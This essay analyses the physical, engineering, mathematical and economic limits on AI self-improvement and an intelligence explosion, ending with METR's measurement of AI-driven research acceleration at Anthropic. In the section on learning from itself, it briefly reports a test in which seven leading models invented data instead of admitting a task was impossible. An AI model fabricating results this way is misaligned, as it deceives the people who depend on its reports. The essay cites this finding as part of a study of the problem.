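E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. One joule, the energy a one-watt lamp uses in a second, could therefore erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. A colder computer has a lower limit, but on Earth its refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the lower temperature saved.

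Ordinary chips can't reach Landauer's limit. When the energy that switches a transistor falls to the level of random heat motion, the transistor turns on and off by itself, as Constantin explains in *The Transistor Cliff*. The chance of an accidental switch is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half at Landauer's limit. An energy of 30kT lowers that chance to less than one in ten trillion. A chip that turned all of that energy into heat at every switch would use about 43 times Landauer's minimum.

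Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle go below it. Most computers erase bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so information is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without such losses. The computer records each step, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record.

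This method, reversible computing, needs more memory and steps, and it saves energy only when circuits run slowly. Correcting errors also erases bits. Engineers have built only small reversible circuits, so nobody knows how far below Landauer's limit a useful machine could go.

The speed of light limits how large a single fast computer can be. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A signal would take at least 42 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and in that time a chip running at three billion cycles a second would complete more than 120 million cycles. If the computer filled the Earth's orbit around the Sun, the delay would be 17 minutes. A machine that large would work more like a society of separate minds than one very fast mind.

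The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an even higher limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how quickly it can move from one distinct state to another. Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram laptop that used all the energy in its mass (E = mc²). It could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, roughly 40 orders of magnitude more than a laptop of 2000, and store about 10^31 bits.

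Lloyd's laptop would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build or control one. The limit he calculated is finite, but Landauer's limit is a better guide to what machines made of ordinary materials might do.

### The room left for improvement

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses these limits to estimate how far AI can progress. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. New software that does the same job with half as many operations doubles effective compute.

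| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude left | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | about 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, using everything the Sun emits | about 9 more | 32 |

The figure for chips comes directly from Landauer's limit. AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the limit, a joule can erase 3 × 10^20 bits, which is enough for 3 × 10^19 operations. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, below the limit.

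This estimate is fairly robust to changes in its assumptions. With 4-bit numbers, each operation would lose about half as many bits, which would add 0.3 of an order of magnitude to the room for improvement. If chips had to use 30kT of energy on each bit to avoid errors, the room would shrink to about five orders of magnitude. But Epoch AI expects the present kind of chip to improve only another 200-fold, or about two orders of magnitude, and the rest would need new technology.

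The same arithmetic supports Chalmers's claim that human brains are far from the physical limits. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10^15 operations per second. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. On these figures, the brain is only about five times as efficient as a 2025 chip and nearly six orders of magnitude below the limit.

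For chip production, Forethought starts from an estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025. It supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Together these give a 300,000-fold increase. Collecting all of the Sun's light, most of which misses the Earth, would multiply that by another billion.

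The software estimate is the largest of the three and the least well supported. Forethought assumed that OpenAI's GPT-6 would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, which implied a training run of 10^29 operations. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one in a human brain, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much training as a person, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Data and learning algorithms better than the brain's would add another four to ten, for a total of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

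Any error in the guessed size of the training run changes the answer by the same factor. If GPT-6 took 10^27 operations instead of 10^29, with nothing else changed, the total would fall from 12 orders of magnitude to 10. The guess of 10^29 was probably too high for a 2026 model. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the largest training run feasible by the end of the decade would take about 2 × 10^29 operations.

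The estimate also implies training times that are hard to believe. If software improved by 12 orders of magnitude, a training run of 10^29 operations would need only 10^17, which an ordinary graphics card could finish in about three hours. With an improvement of 15 orders, the top of the range, it would take ten seconds. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but no physical law supports it either. Unlike the chip figure, which measures the distance to a known limit, the software figure is a guess about how much better than the brain an algorithm could be.

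The limits still leave a lot of room for improvement. If software could improve by only four orders of magnitude and chips by two, effective compute could rise a millionfold without any more chips. Performance would probably rise much less than compute, as it has in the past, but anyone who rejects a large acceleration because of physical limits has to explain why those limits would take effect so early.

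### How fast growth reaches a finite limit

A distant ceiling makes little difference to hyperbolic growth. In the earlier example with p = 2, the quantity started at 1 and became infinite at year 10. It would reach a ceiling of a trillion, 12 orders of magnitude above its starting value, about a third of a millisecond before the end of year 10. Eleven of those 12 orders would come in the final year. A real process would fall behind this curve long before Landauer's limit slowed it, because nobody can build a data centre or train a model in a millisecond.

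Research also becomes harder as a technology approaches its ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this on a scale where 0 is today's ability and 1 is the most current methods can reach. In its main scenarios, the rate at which further progress gets harder is 2/(1 − x), where x is ability. This rate is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the ceiling and 20 at nine tenths. Each improvement speeds up later ones only while the feedback from better AI exceeds this rate. The acceleration therefore ends before ability reaches the ceiling, though a new method could raise the ceiling and restart it.

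Energy use shows the effect of growth rates more concretely. The table shows how long steady growth would take to reach several multiples of today's energy use. The last column shows how much the waste heat would warm the Earth if the energy did not come from sunlight that already falls on it.

| Energy use compared with today | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
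| 10 times | 78 years | 9 years | 0.1°C |
| 100 times | 156 years | 18 years | 1.2°C |
| 3,000 times (solar power on Earth) | 271 years | 31 years | 30°C |
| 3 trillion times (all the Sun's output) | 972 years | 110 years | Only possible in space |

If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take almost three centuries to reach the limit that Forethought gives for solar power on Earth. At 30 per cent, the rate that defines explosive growth, it would take about 31 years. Explosive growth could therefore last only a few decades on Earth if energy use rose in step with output.

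The warming figures follow from the fact that the Earth has to radiate into space all the heat it gains from sunlight and human energy use. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and people use about 2 × 10^13 watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so adding 50 per cent to the heat raises the temperature in kelvin by about 10 per cent. The physicist Tom Murphy used this reasoning in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) to calculate that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years. At 30 per cent a year, it would take about 35 years.

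Murphy's limit is strict for nuclear power, including fusion, and for power beamed down from space, because these bring new heat to the surface. It is looser for solar panels on the ground, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Panels add heat only where they are darker than the land they cover. Computing can also grow faster than its energy use, since chips 1,000 times as efficient could do 1,000 times as much computing for the same heat.

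### Electricity, chips and construction

Shortages of equipment and electricity will affect AI long before Landauer's limit does. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, which is growth of roughly 15 per cent a year. The world could generate this much power, but it also has to reach the data centres. A new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the IEA, and waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

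Companies can avoid part of the wait. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months, and powered many of them with on-site gas turbines. This is harder to repeat across the industry, because turbines also have waiting lists and some communities object to data centres.

Chip factories take longer to build than data centres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. A factory also depends on machines that only a few companies can make. In a study of scaling, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the available power would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, while chip production would allow about 9 × 10^29. A run at the power limit would still be 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4.

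Memory is a less obvious constraint. A chip can work only as fast as data reach it, and Constantin reports that over 20 years processor speed rose 90,000-fold while the speed of ordinary memory rose only 30-fold. Manufacturers can stack layers of memory to move more data at once, but when she wrote, stacked memory cost about $120 a gigabyte, against $3 for the ordinary kind, and heat limited the number of layers. She calculated that if nobody found a way around the problem, the computing power available to a training run would grow only 17-fold by 2040.

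In that scenario GPT-5 would have arrived in 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025. Constantin herself had listed likely ways around the bottleneck, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often. One such algorithm, FlashAttention, tripled the training speed of GPT-2. Her forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by about 2030 may still prove right. Even if it does, manufacturers could stack transistors in layers or design chips for a single purpose. Engineers often find a way around a single bottleneck, so a forecast that extends one for 15 years deserves little confidence.

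Burtsev shows how construction could slow a software explosion. In one scenario, software alone would take about 12 years to go from broadly competent AI to superintelligence, while the computing power needed to run it would rise 100-fold. Computing capacity grows by about 28 per cent a year. The delay depends on how much spare capacity there is when AI first becomes broadly competent. The delays below follow from his assumptions.

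| Capacity compared with what broadly competent AI needs | Delay to broadly competent AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much | None | None |
| Twice as much | None | About 4 years |
| Three quarters as much | About 1 year | About 8 years |

Construction matters even more when software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software makes the same progress in less than six months. If its need for computing power still rose 100-fold, people would have to wait ten years for enough chips to run it, even if they started with eight times the necessary capacity. A laboratory might therefore know how to build a superintelligence long before anyone could use one.

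Burtsev makes clear that these numbers are illustrations, and his growth rate for capacity looks low. Constantin cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew a hundred-million-fold between 2012 and 2023, or more than fivefold a year. Much of that growth came from spending more money on each run, which can't continue at the same pace forever. But if capacity tripled each year, the ten-year wait would fall to a little over two years. Better software could also reduce the computing power that a superintelligence needs. Shortages of power and chips are therefore a good reason to expect an explosion to take years instead of days, but not to expect that it won't happen.

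### Hard problems

Mathematics might limit machines in ways that no new hardware could overcome. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine that rewrites its own code is still running a program, so it can't escape this limit by improving itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a recent theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, no finite amount of internal revision takes a system to a higher class of computing power.

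As far as anyone knows, people can't solve these problems either, so the theorem doesn't stop machines from far surpassing people at the problems that computers can solve. It only shows that even a recursively self-improving machine couldn't solve every problem.

A more practical argument concerns problems that computers can solve, but only very slowly. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) uses this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* to explain P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions computers can check efficiently (NP) is also one they can solve efficiently (P). He considers it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann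 hypothesis has a proof.

The argument against an intelligence explosion is that designing a better AI is a search of this sort. If each extra design choice doubles the number of possibilities, a machine with 1,000 times the computing power can handle only about ten more choices. Exponential growth in computing power would then bring only linear progress in design.

Until October 2026, supporters of this argument could appeal to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. There are 2^n choices, which is more than 10^30 when n is 100. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero, so the minimum number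 of steps grows by a fixed factor with each added variable.

OpenAI's AI proved the hypothesis false, and a computer has checked a version of the proof. The AI's algorithm takes about 2^(n·log log n/√log n) steps, ignoring constants (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works for every n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both algorithms can also count the solutions.

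The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 1 when n is 65,536, so there is no saving. It falls to one half when n is 2^256, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The constants delay any saving further. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility whenever the formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula long enough for the new method to help.

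The refutation therefore removed a formal support for the argument but did not make any machine faster. It also does not affect many hard problems. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of n cities, still take roughly 2^n steps. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost their proofs, but Fortnow points out that they may still be correct.

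<br>

The argument already had a deeper weakness, because theorems of this kind concern the hardest possible cases. Engineers rarely need to solve those cases or find the best possible design. Programs for 3-SAT have long solved many large practical problems by learning from each dead end. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, doubts that any version of the new algorithm will ever outperform these programs. He also asks what, apart from breaking codes, a proof that P equals NP would let people do that they can't already do by other means.

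P versus NP remains open. Fortnow believes P and NP are different but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that many problems that once looked hopeless were solved after centuries of work. Fortnow's confidence may be misplaced, since he admits he failed to foresee AI finding proofs for him within five years. But an answer might not change much for AI. If P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and if they differ, AI could still do well on the problems people care about.

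Mathematics does sometimes give a clear limit on the work that AI needs. Training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. The results OpenAI released in October include an algorithm that takes about n^2.25, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). Any method needs at least about n² steps, because it has to read every number in the tables. For n = 10,000, the three methods would take about a trillion, a billion and a hundred million steps. Even a perfect algorithm would therefore reduce the steps by at most a factor of 10,000 at this size, and the fastest known methods in theory have usually been too complicated to help at practical sizes. Software could still gain more than this by needing fewer matrix multiplications.

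### Whether a machine can learn from itself

A different objection comes from information theory. Developers already train models partly on text that other models wrote, but Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* why a model can't improve forever just by studying its own output.

Suppose that a model Q writes text and a successor R learns to predict it. The average error of R is

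H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the randomness of Q's writing, which R can't reduce. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q and is zero when they are identical. The best possible R is therefore an exact copy of Q, so perfect training on a model's own output produces the same model again.

Imperfect training can make the model worse. In a simplified case, each generation learns only from N samples of the previous one's output. Diversity, the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls by an average of 1/N of its current value per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37 per cent of the original diversity would remain after 1,000 generations. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse.

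Chen and colleagues describe Zenil's argument as an impossibility result, under which a language model can't improve without limit unless it has a new kind of reasoning or a steady supply of outside information. The 2026 paper makes a narrower claim. The share of outside data can shrink to nothing if it shrinks slowly enough. If the share is a half in the first generation, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the model's original errors eventually disappear. But if it is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, half of the original error remains permanently.

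The outside information can also come from sources other than human writing. A chess program can generate all its own games by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won. A model can write proofs and have a proof checker reject the bad ones, or write faster code and time it. Zenil and colleagues accept that all of these can produce real improvement. Their argument applies only to a closed loop, in which the same model makes the proposals and judges them. Leading developers don't rely on such a loop, so the argument doesn't show that their systems will stop improving.

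Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that says processing data can't add information about whatever the data came from. But some information in the data may be unusable until the data is processed. Suppose one of 1,024 boxes contains a ball. The contents of the boxes determine the ball's position, which takes 10 bits to specify. Someone who has opened half the boxes has on average 5.5 of those bits, and someone who has opened them all has 10, even though opening them added nothing to the boxes.

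Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop this point into a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess from the rules alone. Classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine the best moves, but by the new measure it learned a great deal, because it couldn't calculate every game. Similarly, the theorems that AI proved in 2026 all followed from axioms that mathematicians already had.

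Information theory therefore doesn't set a low limit on what a machine can work out by reasoning, but it does limit what the machine can learn about the world without new observations. If two theories fit all the existing data equally well, no amount of computing will show which is right, and someone has to run an experiment that can distinguish them.

The closed loop remains a danger where nobody has a reliable test. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement worked best where a proof checker or a program could judge the results, and worst where models judged themselves. In one test they describe, seven leading models given research tasks with missing data all invented data instead of reporting that the task was impossible. Using a second model as the judge may not solve the problem. When Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of small and medium-sized language models on sequences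 of digits, models from the same family tended to make similar errors. They call this finding exploratory, and it may not hold for the largest models. A machine that can test its ideas against proofs, working code or measurements has much more room to improve than one that can only judge them itself.

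## Whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

Even a machine that can test its own ideas has to find good ones fast enough for progress to keep speeding up. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each further improvement tends to be harder to find. AI research can keep accelerating itself only if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard historical evidence on the second effect. It compares the growth of research effort in several fields with the growth of its results. Thorstad's figure for chips comes from this paper, which finds that the research needed to keep transistor numbers doubling about every two years rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. It finds the same pattern in farming and medicine. For the United States as a whole, it calculates that research effort has to double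 every 13 years just to keep the economy growing at a steady rate.

That rise doesn't show that a feedback loop would fade. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the number of transistors, which matches Forethought's historical r of about 5 for chips. If better chips had done the chip research themselves, that return would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate. Progress can keep accelerating even as ideas become much harder to find, as long as each improvement adds more research effort than the next one needs.

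### The strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this contest as a condition that researchers can try to measure. In their feedback loop, better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. They judge software by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level. For example, the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

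Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the supply of chips and human researchers keeps growing.

The first elasticity is the return to research, which Forethought calls r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, so the estimated return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

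The estimate of how software efficiency affects capability uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among past models, 2.7 times as much training compute was associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. The estimate assumes that making software 2.7 times as efficient has the same effect, which gives an elasticity of 6.5.

Nobody has measured the remaining elasticity, the extra research effort that comes from one more ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work out how large it would have to be. Calling it u, the condition is

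1 × u × 6.5 > 1

so u has to be more than about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over those 16 points, the gain is ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

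With a loop of that strength, a 10 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 5.5 per cent, then 3.1 per cent, then 1.7 per cent. The gains shrink much like those in Chalmers's example, and total about 24 per cent. But a loop with a strength below 1 can still have a large effect while outside inputs are growing. If chips and staff grow steadily and the return to research is 1, the equations imply that a loop of strength L eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − L). For L = 0.56, progress would become about 2.3 times as fast and then stay at that pace.

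### How reliable the inputs are

The fourfold gain is the weakest input, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the 16 points. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

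Other evidence on productivity points to smaller gains. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and its speed by a factor of 3. Experiments are more reliable than surveys, but they have problems too. In one in early 2025, AI made experienced programmers take 19 per cent longer over their tasks. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, programmers from the first study took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The true gain could be much higher, because the results leave out developers and tasks that AI may help most.

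Counting code doesn't settle how much AI speeds up the work either. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but METR (2026) shows that very different speedups could produce that figure. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with engineers spending most of the saved time on other work because extra code was of little use. Or it might have sped up coding much less, with engineers writing far more code because each extra piece was valuable.

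Even a true fourfold gain in people's productivity would less than quadruple total research effort, because research also needs computing power. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If the gain applied only to that third, research effort would rise by a factor of about 1.6.

The return to research is also uncertain. Estimates of growth in software efficiency range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training large models, to tenfold a year for all stages together. Research effort may have grown faster than threefold a year recently, which would mean a lower return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

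The table shows how the answer changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.56 |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applied only to a third of research costs | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Software efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
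| Software efficiency grew tenfold a year | 1.18 |

The plausible values lie on both sides of 1, so the calibration is only weak evidence that the loop falls short. The row about the last 8 points matters most, because Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. In their example, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calibration also leaves out a slower loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips.

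The ECI's arbitrary scale does not affect this result. If Epoch AI doubled every score, the elasticity would rise from 6.5 to 13, but the effort gained per point would halve, so their product would stay the same.

### Too few chips for experiments

AI research requires both thinking and experiments, which need chips. If AI multiplied the thinking while the supply of chips stayed fixed, the result would depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If research depends equally on both and thinking increases a hundredfold, research effort rises 30-fold with an elasticity of 2, but doesn't quite double with an elasticity of 0.5. In the second case, no amount of additional thinking could raise research effort beyond double.

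Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. A company that could easily replace researchers with computing power would have bought a lot more of it, and these companies did. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would leave plenty of room for a software explosion.

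But the leading models also grew, so testing a new idea realistically took more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, and their estimate of the elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments.

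The data can't show which version is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with an estimated 90 per cent of research and development computing power going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change the results, but a ratio that shifted over the years could badly distort the second estimate.

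Forethought responds to the shortage of chips by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This doesn't help if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, because developers will use better algorithms to make the best model more powerful too. Researchers could avoid this problem by learning more from small tests. If results from models a thousandth of the size carried over to full-sized ones, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-sized experiment.

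AI is also getting better at deciding what to try. Anthropic has compared the decisions its models and human researchers make in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models released in 2025.

The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better decisions about which experiments to run could let researchers learn more from the same computing power. But a success rate of 64 per cent doesn't show how much computing power those decisions would save. The saving is also limited, because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments.

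### Improvements that need ever larger models

Software progress may depend on a growing supply of chips. An earlier study estimated that language-model software became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of that gain by training small models with and without the period's main inventions. Together, the inventions they tested made small models only about eight times as efficient. With published estimates for other improvements added, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

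Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it soon replaced an older design, the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach modest performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the large training runs of 2023.

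| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with the size of the training run, and they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. If companies could no longer increase the size of their training runs, much of this kind of progress might stop. Researchers might also overlook the best new ideas, because an invention that greatly improves a large model can look unimportant in a small test.

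This finding weakens the case for the calibration's figure of 6.5, which assumes that better software has the same effect as more chips at any scale. But the evidence has two large gaps. The test models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The study also doesn't cover the later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

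Cunningham and colleagues point out that history may also be a poor guide here. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they had reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI could look for methods that get more out of small training runs, though nobody knows how many exist.

### A million researchers at once

Running more AI researchers speeds up progress only if they do different things. Two teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models ignore this. In those models, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. His counterexample is a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes,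 because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

AI research has steps of this kind too. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but don't make each run much faster. A million AI researchers would also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of doing this, and counts Anthropic's teams of cooperating agents as an example.

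The outcome then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves once AI does all the research. If it keeps up with the growing number of researchers, the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

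Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies, and he expects automation to produce a technological explosion anyway. AIs doing research can share code and records instantly, so replacing human researchers with them could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. But he shares the worry that identical copies would have the same blind spots, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

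Cunningham and colleagues describe an early test in which METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. This suggests that today's agents use up the easy ideas and then gain little from searching further, although the agents' result comes from a single run. A more capable model might find ideas that this one missed.

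### What the latest measurements found

Much of the evidence on these obstacles comes from before AI did a large share of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement since then. Over eleven weeks from August to October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

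The main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers its unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

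METR's staff guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though they think other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures. That change came at about the same time as new training methods and more computing power for each answer. A steeper trend alone is therefore not evidence that AI is improving itself.

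Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't tell whether chip shortages or limits on parallel work are close.

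In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of research as a threshold if AI is the plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an early November filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold, which counts expected as well as observed progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's assessment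 that the company had already crossed the doubling threshold.

The speed-up is harder to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump, at Claude Mythos, could explain the progress across the public models alone, with no other change in pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR studied only Anthropic, so its assessment can't show how much AI has sped up research at other companies.

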